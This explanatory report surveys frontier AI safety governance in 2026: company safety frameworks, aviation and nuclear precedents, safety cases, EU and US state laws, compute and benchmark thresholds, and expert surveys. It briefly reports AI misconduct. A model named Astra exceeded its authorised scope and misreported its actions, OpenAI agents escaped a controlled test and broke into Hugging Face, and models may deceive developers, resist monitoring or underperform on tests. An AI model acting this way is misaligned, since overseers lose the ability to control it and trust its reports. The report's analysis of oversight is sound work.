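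OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons is evidence in the other direction. The model exceeded its authorised scope and was not always honest with users about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, because users would not have liked the model. The decision therefore does not show what OpenAI would do with an unsafe model that customers wanted.

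### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 concerned this conflict between safety and competition. In its earlier framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If they did not, it would pause training whatever its rivals did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in all three of the early policies it compared, so such conditions were central to a framework's purpose.

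Version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework removed the promise to pause development even if competitors did not. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Instead, it promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on risk.

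The argument is sound if Anthropic's rivals are less careful and would not stop if Anthropic did. Anthropic is poorly placed to judge either condition, because it cannot see its rivals' internal safeguards and would benefit commercially from concluding that it should continue. An if-then commitment matters most when keeping it is expensive. A company that can withdraw the commitment at that point has told the public what it intends to do, but has not bound itself. In Anthropic's favour, Stelling and colleagues note that it explained its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do when they weakened their own commitments.

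Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since then. Besides the pauses it announced in August, it delayed pre-training new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. A company may pause without having pledged to, but customers, governments and rivals cannot plan around a decision that depends on the company's judgment at the time.

### What aviation and nuclear power do differently

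A company that builds an airliner cannot decide for itself that the aircraft is safe enough, and the standard it must meet includes a number. For large passenger aircraft, each kind of system failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reached this figure by simple arithmetic. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

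(1/10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 was a convenient guess, but the target is still useful because an engineer can calculate whether a design meets it and an inspector can check the calculation.

In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each one occurs, and trace what happens if each safety system works or fails. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when needed, that sequence damages the reactor core about once in 100,000 years. Engineers add up thousands of such sequences to get a total for the plant, which American regulators compare with a benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation. The calculation fails if one cause disables several systems at once, as the tsunami at Fukushima did in 2011 when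 it flooded the backup generators.

| Practice | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | About one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure | Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (US benchmark) | None that combines probability and severity |
| Calculating the risk | Failure rates of components, combined in a model of the aircraft | Probabilistic risk assessment | Threat models, mostly without probabilities |
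| Permission to operate | Government certificate | Government licence | Usually the developer's own decision |
| Sharing incidents | Confidential US reporting system since 1976 | US industry institute since 1979 | Mostly the developer's own disclosures |

These practices took decades to develop, often after deaths. The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, but its guidance adopted the one-in-a-billion figure only in the 1980s. The first probabilistic study of complete American nuclear plants appeared in 1975, about 18 years after the country's first full-scale commercial plant began operating. Critics found that the study understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for the summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and operator errors, kinds of event that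 the study had identified as important.

Independent regulators also came late. Until 1975, a single American agency promoted and regulated nuclear power. Even an established regulator can depend too much on the company it oversees. The US aviation regulator left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees and did not understand how a new flight-control function could behave. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

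An American accident in 1974 shows the value of sharing near misses. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for all of US aviation.

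Nuclear companies had a commercial reason to cooperate too. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they understood that another accident at any plant could close them all. Most also sold electricity in separate regions, so they could help one another without losing customers. AI developers have the same reason to help prevent accidents at other companies, but they compete for the same customers.

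### Where the comparison misleads

Risk assessment in aviation and nuclear power relies on conditions that AI lacks. Manufacturers use the same valves and pumps for decades, so engineers have long records of how often they fail. The physics of heat and lift stays the same across designs. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and developers release its successor within months. It also has a much wider range of uses than an aircraft.

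But the older industries do not put numbers on everything. Under aviation standards, manufacturers must develop and check flight software more rigorously when a fault would have more serious consequences. The standards do not require a failure rate for the software because testing cannot establish very low rates, and language models present much the same problem. AI companies could also match the rigor of their development and checking to the consequences of failure, without waiting for a way to calculate its probability.

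Targets such as one in a billion apply to accidents, whereas much of the concern about AI involves deliberate attacks. Aviation has no comparable figure for hijacking. American nuclear regulators define the attacking force a plant must be able to resist and stage mock assaults to test its guards. This is much closer to red-teaming than to probabilistic risk assessment, but the regulator rather than the plant's owner defines the attacker and judges the result.

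Not every use of AI needs the same reliability. A chatbot that suggests a bad recipe once in 1,000 answers does little harm. But Stelling and colleagues warn that AI developers may not have decades to learn from accidents, because some harms could be global or irreversible.

### Safety cases

Some researchers want to borrow a more flexible tool from these industries, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer must make a claim, break it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence. The developer must therefore explain why a model is safe enough before it goes ahead, whereas company frameworks normally let a model proceed unless a test finds a problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies this duty to development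 as well as release.

A safety case for a general-purpose model usually rests on one or more of three arguments: the model cannot cause the harm, controls around it would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI could not use the first argument for Astra in cybersecurity because its own tests had shown that the model could cause such harm, so it had to rely on controls and the model's behaviour. Chain-of-thought monitoring is one of the main controls, and OpenAI acknowledged at release that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Unlike a list of safeguards, a written safety case would have to state how much protection remains if monitoring fails.

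In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Mowshowitz thinks the proposal would be far better than current practice if companies fully implemented it, but is not sure it would be enough.

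OpenAI has put part of the idea into practice. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before staff can use it outside research and another before public release. The evidence for these reviews changes with the stage. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, but the model's alignment matters more as it gains access to more systems. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, much faster than the two hours that California alleges for September. Somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order.

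Safety cases can fail when their writers assume the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review found serious errors in its safety case and concluded that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reasoning that its next model is safe because its last five caused no disaster. A reviewer who is free to reject the argument offers some protection, but OpenAI's own leadership and board oversee its reviews, and no outside body has to approve them.

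### Competition and secrecy

A company that delays a release risks losing customers, and it has to guess how careful its rivals are. In a proposal published around 1 December 2026, OpenAI said that its training pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Two companies might each be willing to test for an extra month if the other did the same, but if neither can check, each has a reason to release early.

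OpenAI proposes common standards that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company also wants shared definitions of good evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. It could keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage, but if its members also wrote and checked the rules, the conflict of interest would remain.

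Agreement depends heavily on information, as the proposed measure of capability shows. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss on text. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published results for its own models but calculated them with internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

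Companies have good reasons besides trade secrets to keep some of this information private. When Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, publishing the details before the maintainers could fix them would have helped attackers. A full account of how testers bypass a safeguard would also show others how to do it. If test questions become public, later models may learn the answers, which is why OpenAI had to replace ExploitBench with a test based on newer flaws. Companies that make detailed public commitments can also be sued if they fall short.

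Most of these reasons apply to publication, not inspection. Nuclear plants keep their security plans secret from the public, but the regulator reads them and tests the guards. An AI company could likewise show cleared auditors material it would never publish. G42 has committed to annual external audits of compliance with its framework. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised roughly annual third-party reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its safeguards worked.

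## Why laws and technical thresholds date quickly

Governments can pass laws requiring AI companies to give auditors access, report accidents or hold back products, whatever their competitors do. To write such a law, legislators have to define which AI systems it covers and when stricter duties begin. Developers keep changing the technology, so these definitions can be out of date before the law takes effect.

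### Acting early and acting late

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which lawmakers risk ineffective rules if they act early and avoidable harm if they wait.

Suppose a safety rule would cost society 10 units a year in compliance work and lost benefits. There is a 10% chance that the danger it addresses is real. If it is, it causes 100 units of harm a year without the rule and 50 with it. After one year, everyone will know whether the danger is real. Adopting the rule now would prevent an average of 5 units of harm during that year (10% of 50) and cost 10, so it is better to wait.

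Waiting is worse if nobody can undo the harm, as with open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. If models released in that first year go on causing the same harm for ten years, acting now prevents 50 units of harm on average. A bad rule can also be hard to undo, because companies and officials build their work around it. If lawmakers could not repeal this one for ten years, the loss would be 10 units in the first year. In the nine cases out of ten where the rule proved unnecessary, another 90 units would be lost after that, bringing the average total to 91.

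| Harm from the first year | The rule, once passed | Harm prevented by acting now | Cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with the year | Can end after a year | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| Lasts ten years | Can end after a year | 50 | 10 | Act |
| Lasts ten years | Lasts ten years | 50 | 91 | Wait |

An expiry date can therefore make early action worthwhile, provided lawmakers let the rule lapse if it proves unnecessary. The rule also has to work. If it prevented only 5% of the harm, acting now would prevent 5 units, half of what the rule costs, even if the harm lasted ten years.

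Lawmakers have no reliable figure for any of these quantities, and they won't get one by waiting unless somebody collects the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures that produce evidence, including safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The case for starting these measures early is strong because they cost relatively little and governments can easily drop them, but they prevent little harm on their own.

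### Three years of doublings

If a law takes three years to pass, METR's time horizon will double about five times at the older rate of once every seven months, or nine times at the more recent rate of once every four:

2^(36/7) ≈ 35

2^(36/4) = 512

Lawmakers who started work when models could complete one-hour tasks would finish when models could complete tasks of 35 hours, or of 512.

The risk does not necessarily grow 35-fold or 500-fold as well. The time horizon measures success on tasks that software can mark, and most of those tasks are harmless. The risk also depends on who can use a model, how good its safeguards are and how well potential victims defend themselves. A 35-fold increase might therefore bring no new dangers or several. Not every law dates this quickly, either. A law against fraud, for example, still applies when fraudsters switch from telephones to a new model.

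Some legislatures are also much faster. California's introduced and passed Senate Bill 53 within 2025. But a law's requirements can take effect long after it is signed. Illinois enacted its AI safety law in July 2026, and the audits it requires begin about 18 months later, in 2028. At the same two rates, the time horizon would grow 6-fold or 23-fold over those 18 months.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, so software for choosing job applicants was subject to stricter rules than a spam filter. This assumed that each system had an intended use, but a general-purpose model can sort job applications, write software and answer questions about viruses. Lawmakers therefore added separate duties for such models during the negotiations.

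A second assumption, that the EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses could start on schedule, later proved wrong. These duties depend on technical standards, written by committees, that tell companies how to comply, and on national authorities for enforcement. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that both were late, so the EU postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus.

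| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | First bans apply, for example on social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
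| August 2028 | Duties apply to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts (originally August 2027) |

The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Companies can plan around them, but they may again face duties that nobody has explained in detail. The delay also gives a company with recruitment software a reason to release it by November 2027, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

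The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers took effect more than five years after the AI Act was proposed. The unit that carries out the evaluations had 36 staff at the time they took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

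The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes these requests as more demanding than the name suggests. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The office is small and has acted quickly, but a questionnaire depends on the company's answers in a way that an inspection does not.

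### Thresholds based on computing power

The EU's AI Act and California's law both use training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, to decide who faces the strictest duties. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^26, and most of the duties fall only on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

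The attraction of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each of the model's weights and each word, or fragment of a word, in its training text. For a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments, that gives:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25

This model would be just over the EU's threshold and well under California's. No official would have to judge how dangerous it was, and a small company could tell at once that neither threshold applied to it.

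The threshold assumes that a model's ability depends mainly on its training compute. This was roughly true while developers improved models chiefly by training larger ones. Now they also let models use more compute when answering, mostly to write out longer reasoning, which is called inference-time scaling. Producing each fragment of text takes about two operations per weight, so a 1,000-fragment answer from the model above takes about 4 × 10^14 operations. An answer that uses a million fragments of reasoning takes about a thousand times as many and may be much better, but the model's training compute, and so its legal status, stays the same. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken such thresholds, and Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that rules tied to a single variable such as training scale are likely to be incomplete.

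Better training methods have a similar effect, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing power. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross the threshold, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* points out. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models and catch some ordinary ones. But legislators have copied California's figure into the Illinois law, a failed Utah bill and the leading proposal in the US House of Representatives, so an error in it would affect all of them.

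California considered letting officials change the definition. Amendments to Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given a state body this power from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An early version of Senate Bill 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general, according to another Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis shows that, under the near-final version, the state's Department of Technology could only advise the legislature. Its first review is due by 1 January 2027, with further reviews every year, according to a California Legislature analysis. Requiring a vote to change the definition gives companies certainty but may delay corrections.

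The EU gave its officials more discretion by letting the Commission place a model in the systemic-risk group even if its training compute is below the threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This partly solves the problem of inference-time scaling, but a developer just under the threshold cannot be certain which duties it will have. Regulators also need accurate figures. In an open letter that Uuk reports, three campaign groups and several researchers and politicians point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' computing use and test results.

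### Thresholds based on test scores

A legislature could instead base the threshold on a model's capabilities, as measured by its benchmark score. That is closer to what lawmakers care about, but it assumes that models' scores on the benchmark will continue to differ. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, less time than Illinois allows between signing its law and requiring audits. If a law had imposed stricter duties at 50%, they would soon have applied to every leading model. That may be acceptable for a basic duty that all such models should bear, but it does not work for a series of increasingly strict duties, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

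The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, normally requires independent outside evaluators to test a model that poses systemic risk. A company can skip this testing if it shows, partly by comparing benchmark results, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. But when both models score close to the maximum, the newer one may be far more capable even though their scores barely differ. The Code also considers features such as the models' architecture, which helps, but two models with the same architecture can have learned very different skills.

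Regulators can replace a benchmark once models have mastered it, but they then have to decide what score on the new test matches the old threshold, and there may be no exact equivalent. They must also keep the questions secret, pay people to write new ones, and allow for models that recognise a test and underperform.

### Rules that officials can revise

The Code of Practice is an attempt to write rules that last. The AI Act states the general duties, and the Code describes how to meet them, so the AI Office can update the methods without amending the Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties. They finished more than two months late. Signing is voluntary, but regulators assume a company that follows the Code complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed,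 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a company must estimate the likelihood and severity of at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It may release the model only if every risk is below a measurable limit that the company set in advance. Setting limits in advance makes it harder to relax them for a particular release, as some companies have done with their voluntary frameworks. But each company chooses its own limits and has to publish summaries of its assessments only in some cases. The EU has gained flexibility by letting companies make the hardest decision, which is how much risk is acceptable. The public will see little of how they make it.

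Legislators can also write review dates into laws. In Illinois, large developers will have to review their safety frameworks every year and publish important changes within 30 days. Xavier recommends quarterly or six-monthly reviews for public bodies that use AI, with stricter controls that start automatically if certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear. This proposed framework has not been tested empirically. Training and testing a model can take many months, so if rules change often, they could change between a developer's planning and the model's release. Regulators would also need enough skilled staff to revise the rules well.

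Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* praises Senate Bill 53 for creating continuous feedback through annual updates, quarterly summaries to regulators and incident reports. This feedback will keep the law current only if the legislature acts on it. A revision can also remove protections. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which covered uses such as hiring and lending, with a law that mainly requires companies to notify people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, said this removed many important safety and testing requirements.

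### Duties tied to an outcome

A law can avoid technical definitions by stating the harm a company must prevent. California defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition will probably outlast the compute threshold in the same law because it does not depend on how developers build models.

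The EU's newest ban goes further by basing the duty mainly on the outcome. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company offering a general-purpose image tool breaks the law if the tool can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant modification and the company lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. Adequate safeguards must reflect the state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as filters improve, without an amendment.

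The EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes doesn't define "reliably" with a number, so a company that blocks 99.9% of attempts to generate them cannot know whether a regulator will be satisfied. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. When the ban took effect, the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, so they may also interpret the wording differently.

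Outcome duties work well for harms that happen often enough for regulators to observe and punish. They are less useful against a biological attack, because a fine afterwards would not undo the attack and might exceed what the company responsible could pay. For such risks, a government has to judge a company's precautions before anything goes wrong.

### Independent audits from 2028

Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers' precautions. New York requires a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the state's law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

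An annual audit can adapt because the auditor examines that year's models and safeguards, but the auditor also needs a standard to compare them with. TechNet, an industry group, objected that without national standards or certification, auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments. The law addresses this by having auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI points out in a Capitol News Illinois article, republished by WTOP News, that a company could do everything in its framework, pass the audit and still release something risky. The median framework scored 18% in SaferAI's review, so passing such an audit might not be much evidence of safety.

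Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, wants lawmakers to define what an audit measures before requiring one, and suggests using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. But the EU found that standards can take longer than legislators expect. Letting companies choose and pay their auditors also creates a conflict of interest. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent this.

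The Illinois fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need an audit. Publicity may matter more, since developers must publish audit summaries and send the reports to the state. From January 2027, the law will also forbid seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework. This ban should date slowly because it applies to whatever a company claims at the time, although it may encourage companies to claim less.

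One definition in Illinois's frontier AI law already looks doubtful. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the incidents developers must report include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens "outside a controlled test". Five days after the governor signed the law, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a controlled test. A developer could dispute whether the exception for controlled tests covers agents that have escaped from one.

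### Congress and the White House accord

Federal law could override these state rules. In June 2026, a draft House bill proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Companies complain, with some reason, about conflicting requirements. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 were enacted (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). But a freeze would stop states from correcting their existing laws as well as from adding new ones. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah. His own AI safety bill died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

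The leading House proposal is now the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports strong interest in AI policy among voters. Even so, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and EPIC's Alan Butler did not expect a president to sign one by then.

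The vice president made clear that the Trump administration prefers voluntary agreements to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 29 September, the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

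On 3 December the signers of the AI accord agreed on deadlines with the government. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. It is also to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. A board committee "will aim to" review compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

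| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Outside check | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code | Yes, though the Code is voluntary |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 | No compulsory audit | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | One audit | Yes |
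| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | Some duties from 2027, most from 2028 | Annual audit | Yes |
| White House accord | First deadline on 31 December 2026 | Auditor hired by the company | No |

The main advantage of a voluntary measure like the accord is speed, as its auditors should be at work a year before those in Illinois. However, the companies will hire them a month before the standards for internal controls are due, and will write those standards themselves. A company can also leave the accord without penalty. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then hold a careless developer to those commitments, but that could take years.

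### Defences outside the model

Some protections do not depend on defining a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues include controls on the materials for a biological attack, such as reagents, among the layers of defence in depth. Screening DNA orders is similar. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code may need to buy DNA, and the manufacturer can check who the customer is and compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences. Screening works equally well whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open one or a textbook, so inference-time scaling and better training methods do not create a loophole.

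Screening depends on a database that includes the dangerous sequences. An AI system could design a new sequence that has the same effect as a listed one but gets past screening, so the database and the matching software need regular updates. Attackers may also split an order between several suppliers, find one that does not screen, or use a machine to make the DNA in their own laboratory. Stricter matching would catch more attackers, but it would also delay more legitimate research and require suppliers to examine more of their customers' confidential work.

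In computer security, the equivalent is to repair software faster. Suppose defenders use a closed model to find a security hole, and open models can find the same hole six months later, a gap within the range of current estimates. If the repair reaches users within a month, they are protected at least five months before those open models arrive. If it takes nine months, attackers have three months to use the hole. Governments can speed up repairs by paying for work on widely used free software, whose volunteer maintainers may otherwise receive more reports than they can handle.

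Fast repairs are also risky because a rushed update can stop a hospital's equipment from working, so hospitals have to test updates before installing them. Much of the expense falls on organisations that earn nothing from selling AI. Repairs also don't fix exposed passwords, such as the logins that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face.

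## Expert surveys and the dispute over why safeguards lag

Legislators who must decide before anyone has measured a danger can ask experts to estimate it. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The experts gave high estimates, but lower ones when they assumed better precautions. There are at least four competing explanations for why those precautions are still missing.

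### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. The other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Participants came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America.

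The first round was in September 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In October and November they saw charts of the group's answers, read the reasons behind them and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 took part in all three rounds.

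A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts gave one set of estimates for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and another for a scenario in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
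|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, it stayed above 10% for five: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No average fell below 5%.

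### How much weight the estimates can bear

These percentages are averages of experts' beliefs, and nobody can check them against past frequencies because no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened. Saeri and colleagues chose experts on AI risk over people with a record of accurate forecasts, and they note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but much of the difference from the survey's figures comes from a stricter definition of catastrophe, which in one tournament required 800 million deaths.

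This survey's definition is broad enough to include some fairly familiar harms. According to FBI figures in Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), Americans lost almost $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, including crimes that did not involve AI. At that rate, losses over five years would exceed $100 billion. An expert could therefore have given a high estimate for false information or fraud without imagining a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds for money, lives and institutions may not be equivalent.

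The estimates also cannot be added up to give the overall chance of a catastrophe. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they were all aspects of a single event, the chance would be no higher than the largest estimate, 21.5%. The categories do overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The survey had no question about the overall chance.

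The fall from 18 risks to five reflects the experts' estimates, not measured effects of safeguards. The experts received only a one-sentence description of the pragmatic measures, so one may have imagined stricter testing and another a new international agency. Nobody asked them which measures would work. Several risks were also close to the 10% threshold, and a small change in wording could have moved them across it.

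The survey shows how people who study the subject rank the dangers, and where they agree. They agreed most on who is exposed (users and the public) and who should act (developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies). They disagreed most on how likely a catastrophe is. The survey ended before the incidents of 2026, so its estimates do not reflect them. Its many co-authors include Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray, who both worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the two works are not fully independent.

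### Two panels on safeguards and pace

The United Nations set up its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from all five UN regions. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also describes the evidence dilemma in much the same terms as Bengio and colleagues. This agreement is less surprising because Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa wrote the message that accompanied the report's release.

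Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes a report every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel for the third, which came out on 10 November. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's main conclusions: the pace of the past five years is unprecedented, risks once dismissed as science fiction are now emerging, and governance is fragmented, with little agreement between states. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel's warning that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

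However, the AI100 panel does not assume that the pace will last. It finds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the largest models has become too expensive. It expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. If the pace does continue, the panel says, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

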